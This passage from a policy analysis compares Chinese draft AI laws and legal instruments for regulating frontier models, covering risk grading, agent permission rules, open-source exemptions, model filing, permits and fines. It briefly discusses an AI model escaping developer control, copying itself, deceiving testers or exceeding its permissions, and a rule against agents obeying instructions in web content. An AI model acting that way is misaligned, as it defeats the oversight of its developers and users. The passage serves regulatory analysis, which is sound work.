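Zhejiang's team cut its draft from 174 articles to 99 over almost six months, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Its members visited more than 20 AI and internet companies, exchanged views with ministries, and studied two draft local regulations for Hangzhou.

The organising idea comes from Sun Xiaoxia, who had set it out in June in *中國人工智能立法*. On this view, danger comes less from a powerful machine than from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliably it thinks and what people ask of it. The draft grades each of the three:

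| What the draft grades | Levels | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (能) | Assisted processing, limited automation, high automation, autonomous execution | Autonomy, access to tools, continuous operation, power to change digital or physical surroundings |
| Cognitive maturity (智) | Basic, general, higher, highly controlled | Accuracy, calibrated confidence, error detection, security, human takeover, control of behaviour |
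| Task (事) | Low, general, high impact | Severity and likelihood of harm, number of people affected, whether the result is reversible |

Sun's example is medical imaging, where a system may analyse thousands of scans quickly but reason poorly about rare diseases. It can help with routine scans, but a hospital that let it handle difficult cases alone would create a mismatch. A system that does badly should move to simpler tasks and need not be scrapped.

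The draft presumes a task is high-impact if it affects life and health, personal freedom, major property, public safety or a large number of people, among other things. It also bans certain applications and their development. For everything else, companies would assess whether each version of a system suits a particular use and environment, and repeat the assessment when the system or task changes. According to Sun, this grading should cover every stage from research and testing to retirement.

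The test would suit some frontier risks much better than others. A model that might escape human control would plausibly rate high on autonomy and low on control of behaviour, which the draft would treat as a mismatch. But a chatbot that can only answer questions might count as mere assisted processing on the capability scale, even if it has excellent knowledge of virology. If someone used it to make a pathogen, its reliability would increase the danger, and its developer would never have assigned it that task. A test of fit needs a separate assessment of what a malicious user could do.

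Sun acknowledges that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the results should affect liability. Scholars told Caixin that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. But people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and assessing each version for each use could easily create more paperwork than the draft removes, unless the drafters group similar uses together.

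### Rules for agents in Zhejiang's second version

The November version adds detailed rules on agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. Yang Feng (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, explains them with examples from one of the drafters, Li Wenlong. If a user asks an agent to compare two restaurants' prices, it must not order a meal. If the user sets a budget and lets it choose, picking a fairly expensive dish is not a violation. An agent may have only the permissions its task requires, and it must not widen them by reinterpreting the task or calling other tools.

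If the consequences could be serious or hard to reverse, an agent may transfer money, delete important data or control devices only with human confirmation or within limits the user has set in advance. Companies must protect login credentials and prevent agents from treating outside content, such as text on a web page, as instructions. Users can pause a task or withdraw permission, and the company must then stop any further action within its control.

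Much of the user protection applies after something has gone wrong. The company that dealt with the user must accept a complaint even if another firm's model caused the error. Whoever holds the relevant records should normally answer a justified request for them within 15 working days. Companies pay compensation according to their fault, degree of control and contribution to the damage. Using an agent does not by itself make the user responsible for everything it does, and the agent is never a legal person.

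The second version also deals with competition. If a food-delivery platform lets its own agent place orders through an interface, it may not refuse another company's agent merely because the two compete. The platform can set conditions based on safety, capacity or cost, but it must explain them.

Loss of control would often begin with an agent that exceeds its permissions, so these rules could be useful well beyond takeaway orders. But they rely on the user to notice the problem. When a developer runs agents inside its own laboratory, the developer is also the user. It can stop the agent, but nobody outside the company has a reason to request the records.

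### A new office or the existing ministries

The Academy's draft would create a National AI Office responsible for developing and managing AI (Article 12). The office would control the negative list, set rules, organise monitoring and audits, and investigate violations (Article 51). The draft also provides for specialist enforcement staff (Article 57), who would matter for frontier models because few officials are equipped to evaluate them.

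Shi argued that the office would need explicit powers of investigation and enforcement, and that the law would also have to limit the powers of existing agencies. The first version does little to limit those powers. It requires other departments to cooperate according to their responsibilities. In the translation, permits go to "the state body responsible for AI" but filings go to "the government body with authority over the matter", so the CAC might keep its register. The office would also have to promote AI as well as regulate it, which may make it hesitate to refuse a permit to a national champion.

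Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer who also wrote for the forum, expected friction between the draft and data protection law. The draft's security assessments and filings would overlap with existing ones, and its categories of developer, provider and user do not match the roles in the Personal Information Protection Law. A comprehensive law that leaves older laws in place can therefore add to the duplication its supporters complain about.

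Zhang's team avoids a fight over a new agency by having existing departments each regulate AI within their own areas, under a national coordination mechanism (Articles 58 to 60) and with advice from an expert committee (Article 68). The ministries would find this easier to accept, so the law would probably be easier to pass. But general-purpose models don't belong to any one industry. If the law doesn't name a lead agency for them, the coordination mechanism will have to choose one, and until it does, no agency will be clearly responsible for enforcing Article 77.

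### Open-source models

China's leading developers often publish their models' weights, so an exemption for open source could determine how many of the most capable models a law covers. Zhang's draft has the broadest exemption, with Article 95 excluding "free and open-source AI" from the entire law. On its face, this would let a company train a model as capable as any in China, publish it free of charge and avoid all the duties on critical or general-purpose AI.

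The drafters may not have meant to exclude all open-source models from the law. Under Article 90, the provider of a foundation model shares liability if it knows, or should know, that another company is using the model illegally and fails to act. The article makes an exception for open-source models, which would be unnecessary if the law never applied to them. Perhaps the team wanted a full exclusion only for non-commercial projects. But a company can give away its model's weights and still earn money from hosting or cloud services, and the draft does not cover that case.

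The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinion is narrower and offers protection to developers that give code away and disclose its risks. In CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains the reasoning: open source helps AI develop, the developer charges nothing, and the developer can't control what others later do with the code.

That last point is fair when a court is dividing up the cost of an ordinary infringement. For catastrophic risks, it leads to the opposite conclusion, because the less control a developer has after release, the stronger the case for checks beforehand. A company can withdraw a dangerous chatbot from its servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

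Developers may have to change their licences to meet the court's condition. In *最高院出台新规*, the lawyer You Yunting (2026) reviewed the licences of leading Chinese open models. Those for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 contain a short disclaimer but don't describe functions or risks. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B uses a longer standard licence that also omits AI-specific risks. You Yunting expects companies to revise these texts soon. Developers often describe risks in technical reports instead, so the licences alone probably understate how much they disclose. A court might well accept disclosure in those reports.

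### How the drafts compare

| | Academy, first version | Zhang's draft | Zhejiang, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for stricter duties | Place on the negative list; being a foundation model | Designation as critical AI; being general-purpose AI | High-impact task; mismatch of capability, maturity and task |
| Main safety duty | Permit; risk management and outside oversight for foundation models | Risk assessments and emergency plan; alignment for general-purpose AI | Assessment of fit; limits on agents' permissions |
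| Timing | Before development or provision | Before provision, then at least yearly for critical AI | For each version, use and environment, and after changes |
| Overseer | National AI Office | Existing ministries, with a coordination mechanism | No details in press accounts |
| Maximum company fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | No details in press accounts |
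| Open source | No separate rules until the second version | Excluded if free | No details in press accounts |

### What would apply before release

Suppose a company trains a model and finds in its own tests that the model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The company decides not to release the model but uses it internally to write software. The 2023 generative AI measures would not apply.

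Under the Academy's first version, the outcome depends on whether the negative list includes frontier models. If it did, the company would have needed a permit before it started development and would have had to carry out safety evaluations during it (Article 42). The regulator could have refused the permit. (Whether such a permit needs a statute is a separate legal question.) If the list did not include frontier models, the company would still have to manage the risk under Articles 38 and 43, and its oversight body might object, but the company would not have to report the test result. The AI office could summon the company and order it to suspend work (Article 54) only if it learned of the result some other way.

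Under Zhang's draft, the company would have to report the result of its safety assessment under Article 77. A regulator would need this information most. But Article 95 also excludes "AI scientific research activities" without defining them. A company could argue that training and testing a model is research until it launches a product. The argument is weaker once its engineers use the model for everyday work, but by then the model will have existed for some time.

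Zhejiang's draft would require the company to assess whether the model suits its task. Writing internal software might not count as high-impact, and a model that writes good code and stays within its permissions might pass the assessment. The company would find the biological risk only if the rules required it to look for abilities unrelated to the task.

If the company published the weights, the Academy's draft, with frontier models on its list, would require a permit covering that kind of release. Zhang's draft would impose nothing if the model was free, even though anyone could then use it.

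Fairly small changes would close most of these gaps. The Academy's team could add models above a stated level of computing power to the list and require developers, as well as providers, to report incidents. Zhang's team could limit both exclusions in Article 95 so that they never apply to the most capable models. The EU's AI Act is a precedent, since its exemptions for open-source general-purpose models do not cover those with systemic risk. None of the three teams has proposed which test result should stop a release, and deciding that would take longer.

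## The case for a short basic law with detailed rules beneath it

Under the third position, the legislature would pass a brief statute with principles, risk tiers and powers, and ministries would set the duties through existing and new targeted rules. This would postpone most of the choices that make the scholars' drafts longer.

The idea has support beyond the team that drafted such a law. Li Shuguang, the dean of law at Tianjin University, called in September 2026 for faster work on an "AI Basic Law", according to China Science Daily's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026). Dai Xin of Peking University told Legal Daily that legislation should concentrate on a top-level framework, which would make the whole industry pay attention to certain values and interests and settle who decides what and by which procedure. Caixin reported that the NDRC promised "foundational, comprehensive" legislation in November,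 which could be similar.

### The Nanjing draft

Scholars at Nanjing University Law School published their "AI Basic Law 1.0" on 9 April 2026. The lead author is Chen Kun, whom Southeast University's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Legislation Seminar Successfully Held* (2025) lists as the school's vice dean. The draft is 13 pages long, against about 30 each for the Academy's draft and Zhang Linghan's, according to AI Safety in China. Its brevity is deliberate, since Article 2 leaves the details to lower-level instruments such as departmental rules. The main provisions are:

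- **Prohibited uses (Article 25).** Nobody may use AI to harm national security, commit terrorism, seriously violate people's dignity or manipulate minors. The article also bans unlawful discrimination and surveillance when they happen on a large scale.
- **High-risk activities (Article 26).** These include activities that affect life, safety, major property, fundamental rights or major public interests. The article also lists critical infrastructure, court judgments, administrative enforcement, education, employment, finance and healthcare. A last group covers systems with certain capabilities that may trigger systemic risk.
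- **Duties by role (Articles 29 to 36).** Developers, providers, deployers and users each have their own obligations.
- **Rights of affected persons (Articles 37 to 42).**
- **Limits on the state's own use of AI (Articles 48 to 51).**

Much of Article 25 covers conduct that is already illegal, and two of its six items apply only to "unlawful" discrimination or surveillance. Article 26 probably matters more because it is so broad. A hospital's diagnostic software, a school's marking tool and a bank's loan-approval system could all be high-risk. Ministries could give the milder cases light duties, but they could not remove a category from the law, since a departmental rule may not contradict a statute.

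The separate duties for developers are promising for frontier safety. Unlike the 2023 generative AI measures, they could cover a model that is never offered to the public, if the duties start before release.

The rights of affected people would help less. A right to complain is useful to someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected, but nobody can identify the victims of a catastrophe in advance. The limits on the state are a better argument for a statute, because the CAC can hardly restrain the courts or the police with a departmental rule.

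### Four laws in parallel

The Nanjing draft is abstract partly because Chen Kun never meant it to stand alone. In 2025 Chen argued for four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk regulation, innovation promotion and AI in the public sector. The draft would serve as the basic law, and frontier safety duties would fit most naturally in the risk statute.

Dividing the work this way would let lawmakers write a risk statute without also turning it into an industrial policy, and give the two jobs to different agencies. The Academy's draft would instead have one office both promote AI and refuse permits.

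Four laws would be hard to pass, since even the single AI law on the official plans has not yet reached its first reading. The innovation statute would probably be the easiest of the four because promoting industry is popular. Lawmakers might well adopt the basic law and the innovation statute and leave the risk statute for later. Frontier duties would then depend on whatever rules ministries chose to write under Article 2.

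China passed general provisions first when it wrote its Civil Code. The legislature adopted the General Provisions of the Civil Law in 2017 and completed the code in 2020. Older statutes on contracts, property and torts remained in force in the meantime, so the general provisions were never the only civil law. The targeted AI rules could likewise supply the detail beneath a basic law for recommendation algorithms, AI content labels and AI companions, but not for a frontier model that a company uses only in-house, which they barely cover.

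### Common rules above, specific rules below

Xu Wei and Zhang Limei propose a similar structure after comparing China with the EU. They think a single statute is slow to write and fits different industries badly, while separate rules can contradict one another. They therefore favor a "general-plus-specific" (总—分) model, which they credit to Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University. The national legislature would set out the rules common to all uses of AI, and further legislation would cover particular uses.

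Some supporters of a short basic law argue that the EU had reason to put so much into one act, because its member states might otherwise have written conflicting laws and split the European market. They say China doesn't have this problem because it has one national legislature. It can also respond to new uses as they appear, so its general law can leave room for later rules.

Unlike the Nanjing draft, Xu and Zhang Limei's model would bring the important content of the three existing rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI into the new AI legislation. It would also create a national AI authority to coordinate the work, while sector regulators would write detailed rules for fields such as medicine, finance and transport.

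In the version taken from Shen, local legislatures write the specific regulations. That may suit self-driving taxis, which a city can test on its own streets, but it would be a poor way to regulate frontier models. A developer could train its model in whichever city had the weakest rules, and an accident would also affect people outside that city.

Xu and Zhang Limei also want risk tiers that change over time. They would treat automated driving as high-risk at first and lower its tier as the technology and roads improved. For frontier models, the tier may often rise instead, since developers keep adding capabilities to products that regulators have already classified. The article allows for this by briefly proposing that the AI authority set stricter safety standards as models become more capable, but it does not specify which capabilities would count.

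Another 2024 article, *论人工智能立法的基本路径* ("The basic path of AI legislation"), questions whether regulators can reliably sort AI risks into tiers. It proposes a flexible framework of abstract rights and duties, including some new kinds of rights, with regulatory sandboxes and delegated legislation to adapt the rules. In research and development, the framework would respect scientists' autonomy and build ethics into their work. Such a basic law would leave frontier model training mostly to ethics review.

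In October 2026, Procuratorate Daily reported a consensus among scholars against both an all-embracing law and inaction. This consensus supports a basic law less than it may seem to, because the scholars still disagree about what to pass. Liu Yanhong of the China University of Political Science and Law comes fairly close to proposing a basic law. Liu thinks a unified law would not suit the speed of China's AI development and that scattered laws cannot regulate its risks systematically, and so proposes a "coordinated" model that combines adaptability with a coherent system. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University would instead rely as far as possible on repeatedly revising and interpreting existing laws, which might not require a basic law. Li Shiliang, a lawyer and NPC delegate, considers comprehensive AI legislation necessary in the long run.

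### Which catastrophic risks the draft would catch

Articles 25 and 26 contain no category for frontier models, so their more general wording would have to cover catastrophic risks. It does this unevenly:

| Risk | Closest wording | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a model to make a biological weapon | Bans on terrorism and harm to national security; activities that affect life | What the developer must do before anyone tries |
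| Someone uses a model to attack a power grid | The same bans; activities that affect safety or major property | Whether the developer shares responsibility for the attack |
| A model escapes its developer's control | Automated decision-making that may trigger systemic risk | Whether copying itself or deceiving its testers would count |
| Someone steals a model's weights | No direct match | Whether developers must protect the weights at all |
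| A company uses a dangerous model only in-house | Activities that affect life or safety | Whether training or testing is already a high-risk activity |

The first two rows show the limits of banning uses. A terrorist who plans to release a pathogen is already breaking far more serious laws, so the ban adds little deterrence. The ban also doesn't cover the company that trained the model, because that company has not used it for terrorism. Article 26 and the developer's duties would determine whether the company had to test the model for dangerous knowledge.

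Article 26 could apply to the company because a model that helps people make pathogens affects life, but ambulance dispatch systems and medical chatbots do too. If the frontier model were placed in the same tier, ministries might give it the same duties, such as record-keeping and human review, which would do little to stop a determined attacker.

The group based on capabilities has a gap, although it looks more suitable at first. It names five capabilities: "large-scale dissemination, automated decision-making, deep synthesis, social mobilization, or cross-border diffusion". Three or four of these concern the spread of content and its effect on the public, which the CAC has focused on since the first algorithm rule. An autonomous agent fits under automated decision-making, but a chatbot with expert knowledge of virology doesn't fit comfortably under any of the five, even though its systemic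 risk might be greater.

Sun Xiaoxia warned in general terms that a law built only around lists of risks may not keep up with AI's capabilities as they develop. This criticism only partly applies to Article 26, which does list capabilities, but the wrong ones for catastrophic misuse. Li Shuguang's proposal to identify risks by both capability and setting would be a better starting point, particularly because Li also wants rules on the identity, authorisation, records and control of AI agents.

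A later rule could repair much of this. It might begin by stating that training or using a model above a certain amount of computing power, or above a certain score on tests of hacking or biological knowledge, is a high-risk activity under Article 26. It would then need to:

- require the tests before internal use as well as before release;
- state which results oblige the developer to add safeguards or stop;
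- set security standards for the weights;
- give developers a deadline for reporting escapes and other serious incidents; and
- give an agency or outside evaluator access to check the results.

The first step is legally the most delicate. Ministries can interpret a statute's categories, but they can't add new ones. To cover the virology chatbot, they would have to rely on the words about life and safety, and a developer could object that training a model does not yet affect anyone's life. Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by adding dangerous scientific and cyber capabilities to Article 26, or by letting the State Council add capabilities to the list. Either change would take a sentence or two, so the basic law would stay short.

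The company in the earlier example finds that its unreleased model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and uses the model internally to write software. If the Nanjing draft became law tomorrow, officials could plausibly argue that this was a high-risk activity, but until a later rule set a test and a threshold, the company could argue just as plausibly that it had done nothing wrong.

### Whether a basic law would stay empty

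Critics can fairly object that the detailed rules may never follow. Zhi Zhenfeng warned about empty principles in comprehensive laws that try to cover everything, and the warning applies at least as well to a law that deliberately omits details. A basic law could end up as a longer version of the Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI, which sets no detailed duties.

Even when ministries write the later rules, they can take years to do so. The original Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017 and required the State Council to define the scope of "critical information infrastructure", whose operators had stricter duties. The regulation defining it took effect in September 2021. A similar delay for frontier models would be more serious, since developers release several generations of models in four years.

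One reply from supporters of a basic law is that it would have detailed rules beneath it from the first day. Filing, labelling and the companion rules would continue, with a clearer place in the legal system. This is a good reply for most AI products but a weak one for frontier models, where the existing rules leave the largest gaps.

The stronger reply is that ministries now lack a clear legal basis for some of what they already do in model filing, and have even less of one for imposing new duties on companies that offer nothing to the public. A basic law that set duties for developers and created a high-risk tier could provide that basis. Ministries could then write a frontier rule without asking the legislature to agree on every test and threshold, and could revise it when the tests became outdated.

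The value of this depends on a few sentences in the statute. A general statement that lower-level instruments will provide the details, like the one in Article 2, does not assign the work to any particular ministry. If the law told a named agency to write rules on the most capable models, that agency would normally have a year to do so. It could still miss the deadline, but there would at least be a record that it had.

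Lawmakers could also put two or three duties in the statute itself, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before internal use and reporting serious incidents. These duties would bind developers before the detailed rules were ready. However, the reporting duty would require ministries to agree on who receives the reports, and a dispute over that could delay a short law almost as easily as a long one.

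## What each kind of legal instrument can impose on frontier developers

The three positions differ on whether China should pass a statute. This matters less for frontier safety than it seems, because a State Council regulation could impose most of the duties in the scholars' drafts without a vote by the legislature. It could require tests and permits, set large fines and allow authorities to close a business. Departmental rules, which make up most of the targeted rules, are much weaker. Ministries could still use them to make developers test their models and report the results, if a higher-level instrument provided a basis for it.

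### Powers at each level

The limits come from the Legislation Law, the Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing* (2019) and *Administrative Penalty Law of China* (2021), and a State Council notice on applying the penalty law, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施〈中华人民共和国行政处罚法〉的通知* (2021).

| Power | Departmental rule | State Council regulation | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add duties for developers | Only with a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order | Yes, within the State Council's administrative powers | Yes |
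| Create a permit | No | Yes, if no law covers the matter | Yes |
| Set fines | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 in some harmful cases; more with State Council approval | Yes, with no general ceiling | Yes, with no general ceiling |
| Halt or close a business | Only where a higher instrument already allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Create crimes or detention | No | No | Yes |

Notices, filing guides and other documents below departmental rules can't create permits or penalties. This is probably why the 2025 labelling measures, which the CAC issued as a notice, refer to other laws and rules for their penalties.

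### Duties and permits

Article 91 of the Legislation Law bars ministries from adding duties or expanding their own powers without a higher-level basis. The CAC would therefore need such a basis both to make a private laboratory test its models and to send inspectors into it.

Article 91 does not specify how explicit that basis must be. Ministries would probably cite the Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI, which commits the state to stronger security supervision. A developer could reasonably object that this commitment places no duty on companies, but the objection might not stop the ministries, which have already based detailed duties on fairly general language in higher laws.

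The rules on permits are much clearer. Article 12 of the Licensing Law allows permits for activities that directly affect state security, public safety or people's health, and for important products that must pass technical tests. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is clearly covered. Under Article 14, a law can create the permit, or administrative regulations can if there is no law on the matter. Ministries may add detail to an existing permit, but their rules "shall not create additional administrative licensing" (Article 16).

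Article 13 lets the state forgo a permit if companies, the market, industry bodies or later supervision can handle the problem. Opponents of a permit would cite this article, and they would have a good argument in the case of ordinary chatbots, which regulators can have corrected after launch. The argument fails for published weights, because regulators can't recall them.

Any instrument that creates a permit must also specify which authority grants it, the conditions, the procedure and the time limit (Article 18). The drafters of a short basic law would therefore have to add several articles to create a frontier permit properly, or they could leave the permit to a State Council regulation.

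The Licensing Law also offers a way to bring in outside evaluators. Article 28 favours having qualified technical organisations, rather than officials, inspect equipment and products that directly affect public safety, and makes those organisations liable for their conclusions. Outside evaluators would help because few officials know how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. Liability might make evaluators more careful, but it could also deter them, since nobody can guarantee that a model lacks a particular ability.

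### Fines and closures

Where no law or administrative regulation exists, Article 13 of the Penalty Law lets ministries create only three penalties: a warning, a public notice of criticism and a limited fine. The State Council's notice usually caps the fine at 100,000 yuan, and raises the cap to 200,000 yuan only if the violation both concerns life, health or financial security and has harmful consequences.

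That condition is awkward for frontier safety. If a ministry requires developers to test for biological capabilities and a company skips the test, the lower ceiling applies until someone gets hurt, even though the test is meant to prevent that harm.

A ministry can exceed the ceilings if the State Council approves a higher fine, which would not require a new administrative regulation. That approval would not allow the ministry to add a permit requirement or an order to close. Under the notice, ministries should also seek a law or administrative regulation if a fine in a departmental rule needs to continue at a higher legal level.

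Regulators must also confiscate illegal gains (Article 28). This could hurt a company that sells access to a model, but a company that only uses the model in-house or gives the weights away may have no obvious gains to confiscate. A company that proves it was not at fault isn't penalized unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise (Article 33). A departmental rule therefore couldn't punish a developer for the theft of its weights if the developer proved it was not at fault.

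Orders to suspend or close a business are a separate type of penalty, which ministries cannot create. Yet the 2023 generative AI measures let regulators suspend a service, and the companion rule lets them order a provider to stop. Ministries can defend these provisions by pointing to a higher law that already allows the penalty. They could also describe a suspension as a safety measure, but the State Council's notice forbids drafters from disguising penalties as other administrative measures. A frontier developer facing the loss of its main product would have good reason to contest such an order.

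Provincial people's congresses can impose more on developers than the CAC can. Where no national law or administrative regulation covers the matter, a local regulation can create a permit requirement. It can also create any penalty except detention and the loss of a business licence. Beijing's municipal people's congress could in principle require a permit to train very large models. But local permits cannot legally keep out companies from other regions, and a developer could avoid the requirement by training elsewhere.

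### How filing controls companies without a permit

Article 2 of the Licensing Law defines a permit as an authority's approval of a specific activity after examining an application. Model filing fits this definition in practice. A departmental rule can't create a permit, so the procedure depends on the claim that filing is not one.

Chinese scholars disagree about the legal nature of filing. Wang Youhai (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, counts about 110 laws and 270 administrative regulations that involve filing. Wang argues that filing should give the government information without prohibiting the activity, and lists "filing-style permits" among the abuses that harm companies. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, wants algorithm filing recognised as a purely factual act, which roughly means that the agency records something without changing anyone's rights. Wang rejects that classification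 for filing in general.

Whether filing is a record or a permit could decide a lawsuit. If filing only records facts, a company may struggle to challenge a refusal, because formally the CAC has taken nothing away. But the CAC would then struggle to explain why the company couldn't launch. If filing is really a permit, the company can sue under the Licensing Law and argue that the ministries had no power to create it.

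In other areas, official Chinese policy treats filing as a lighter requirement than approval. A national list of 523 business permits due for reform, *中央层面设定的涉企经营许可事项改革清单（2021年全国版）* (2021), includes changing an approval to a filing as one of four ways to reduce the burden on companies. Almost the opposite has happened to AI developers, whose filing requirement became an approval requirement.

Filing has this effect partly because the CAC doesn't have to stop a company directly. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, according to the law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The operator cited the deep synthesis provisions and told developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China. A developer whose app is removed this way loses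 most of its distribution without receiving a penalty it could appeal.

The other source of control is informal discussion before a decision. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, companies treat talks with the provincial CAC office before submitting anything as standard practice, though no regulation requires them. Officials can raise concerns in these talks without writing them into a rule, and a company that expects to file another model next year has little reason to sue over the current one.

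The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes a debate over whether Chinese regulators are putting "AI in chains" or giving it a "helping hand". Informal filing lets them do either, because officials can question one company closely and approve another with little scrutiny without changing the published rules.

### How far filing could stretch to capability tests

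Within months, the CAC could plausibly make Ng's suggested biological test part of model filing and refuse to issue a filing number until it was satisfied with the results. The workload would be manageable if the CAC limited the test to the largest models. Companies completed 446 filings in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), but only a small share of those services could have run on a newly trained frontier model.

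Making the test formally compulsory would be harder. The State Council General Office's 2018 notice, *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知*, forbids officials to use documents below the level of rules to create permits or add permit conditions. If filing is a permit, a new template can't add a biological test as a condition. If it isn't, the CAC has more freedom to change the template but less reason to refuse a filing over a failed test.

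Some reformers would narrow the CAC's role in filing. The article *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* proposes limiting the authority to receiving materials and reviewing procedure, and relying more on random inspections and credit ratings after filing. This would make filing more predictable for ordinary companies, but it would also remove the informal veto that makes filing useful for frontier safety, so China would need a formal permit requirement to replace it.

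The bigger problem is that companies only have to file when they offer a product to the public. A developer with a popular chatbot would probably answer questions about an unreleased model, because it needs the CAC's goodwill for its next launch. A laboratory with no public product has much less reason to answer. Even with the chatbot developer, the CAC would normally ask only when the model was ready to launch, perhaps months after the company's engineers began using it.

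Ministries could extend a departmental rule to earlier stages, and the CAC proposed roughly that in April 2023. Kawashima's *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025) notes that the draft generative AI measures covered everything from development to service provision, before the final version shifted sharply towards promoting innovation. Han Kun's *平衡与发展* (2023) credits public comments for the exclusion of research and internal use, which reduced the burden on developers and reassured companies that wanted to use AI at work.

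So the exclusion looks more like a policy choice than a legal limit. A new rule could cover the most capable models again while still exempting other research, though a published draft doesn't prove that the CAC had the power to enforce it.

### A State Council regulation

The State Council can solve most of these problems without waiting for an AI law. Article 72 of the Legislation Law lets it write regulations to implement existing laws or to address matters within its administrative powers under the constitution. Public safety and the management of industry are plausible grounds for regulating frontier developers.

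A regulation of perhaps 30 articles could cover developers that use more than a stated amount of computing power. It could require them to notify the government before a large training run, test the model before internal use, protect its weights, obtain a permit before release and report serious incidents. It could also set fines as a percentage of turnover. The regulation would give ministries the clear legal basis they now lack for updating the tests and thresholds through departmental rules.

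This would still be targeted regulation, because it would cover one kind of AI. Scholars who prefer narrow rules could support it without changing their minds about a comprehensive law.

For a permit alone, the State Council has an even shorter route. When necessary, it can create one by issuing a decision, and must then promptly propose a law or write a regulation unless the permit is temporary (Article 14 of the Licensing Law). Such decisions already support some ordinary permits, including one for commercial refuse collection. If the government were told about an alarming test result, a temporary permit for releasing certain models would be a sensible response.

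The main obstacle to a State Council regulation is getting the ministries to agree. Such a regulation would not have to wait for the legislature, but the CAC, MIIT and the science ministry would still argue over who receives the test results. The State Council's 2026 plan also includes no AI regulation. The revised measures on internet information services could add a permit for public models, but rules on in-house research would not fit well in a text about internet services.

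A regulation is also easier to undo than a law. At a meeting in August 2020, the State Council cancelled a separate approval for foreign investment in basic telecoms, which one of its own regulations had created. Ministries that want to promote AI could press it to cancel a frontier permit requirement in the same way once public attention had moved on. Repealing a law would at least require another vote by the legislature.

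Some measures require a law. Only a law can make it a crime to train a model without a permit or to hide a test result. Shifting the burden of proof onto developers in civil cases, as Zhang Linghan's draft does for providers of critical AI, probably requires one too, because the basic civil system is reserved for laws. The legislature can authorise the State Council to regulate some reserved matters before a law is passed, for up to five years, but not crimes or detention.

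### One dangerous model under four systems

In another version of this example, the company's own tests again show that its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Its engineers use the model in-house for six months, and then the company publishes the weights for free.

The table compares the present rules with three alternatives. The State Council regulation is the one sketched above, and no official draft of it exists. The comprehensive law is the Academy's first version, with frontier models on its negative list. The basic law is the Nanjing draft as it would stand before ministries write any rules for frontier models.

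| Stage | Present rules | State Council regulation | Comprehensive law with a negative list | Basic law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ethics review, possibly by the company's own committee | Notice to the regulator; protection of the weights | Permit before development starts | Developer's general duties, if training counts |
| Six months of internal use | No specific duty to test for the danger or report it | Tests before use; report; possible order to stop | Risk management; new permit if the risks change | Arguably a high-risk activity, with no set test |
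| Release of the weights | No specific rule on weights | Permit before release | Permit covering release | Still no set test or threshold |

**Training.** Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A rule that applies only to models with dangerous biological capabilities would therefore take effect too late, so the regulation uses computing power instead. The negative list would involve the government at the same stage and let it refuse permission, but it would have little evidence on which to decide.

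The Licensing Law lets the government withdraw a permit in the public interest if circumstances change greatly after it is granted, but the Chinese text of Article 8 requires the government to compensate the holder for losses. If the government withdrew a permit because tests found a dangerous ability halfway through training, the developer might claim the cost of the abandoned run. Drafters could reduce this risk by making the permit conditional from the start on later test results.

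Under the present rules, a developer can give hundreds of its engineers access to a model for internal use without telling the government what its tests found. The CAC could ask for the results, but it would first have to know about the model or the tests.

A departmental rule requiring a test and a report would close the legal gap, but a company that ignored it for six months would normally be fined at most 100,000 yuan if nobody was harmed. A State Council regulation could allow fines of up to 5% of turnover, the percentage in Zhang's draft. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan, that would be 500 million yuan. The regulator could also order the company to stop using the model.

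Under the Academy's draft, the company would already have a development permit. It might need a new one if the test result counted as a change in the risks, but the company could argue that the model and its use had not changed and that it had only learned something about them. A clause requiring developers to report dangerous test results would resolve this uncertainty.

The basic law could make penalties harder to impose if it gave developers duties but set no penalties for breaking them. Ministries may create small fines only where no law or administrative regulation exists, so a company could argue that they had lost even the power to fine it 100,000 yuan. The State Council might then have to add the missing penalties in an implementing regulation, which Article 11 of the Penalty Law would allow after wide consultation.

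**Release.** Under the present rules, the company may be able to upload the weights without filing anything. If it also runs a public chatbot on the model, it must file the chatbot first, but the model could pass the current assessment despite its knowledge of pathogens. Other companies that built public services on the weights would have to deal with the regulator. According to the consultancy AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, a business that deploys a model independently or modifies its weights may need full filing instead of the simpler registration. These requirements would not cover a person who downloads the weights and runs them at home.

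Nobody can recall published weights, so the power to suspend or revoke a permit is of very little use after publication. Both the State Council regulation and the negative list would need to prevent the upload, so they would depend on the company applying honestly.

Criminal liability would add most here. Even a fine of 5% of turnover falls mainly on the company, and a manager who expects releasing the weights to make the company famous might accept that risk. The prospect of prison could change the manager's decision, but unless releasing the weights is already a crime, only the legislature can make it one.

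## Where Chinese rules and standards address catastrophic risks today

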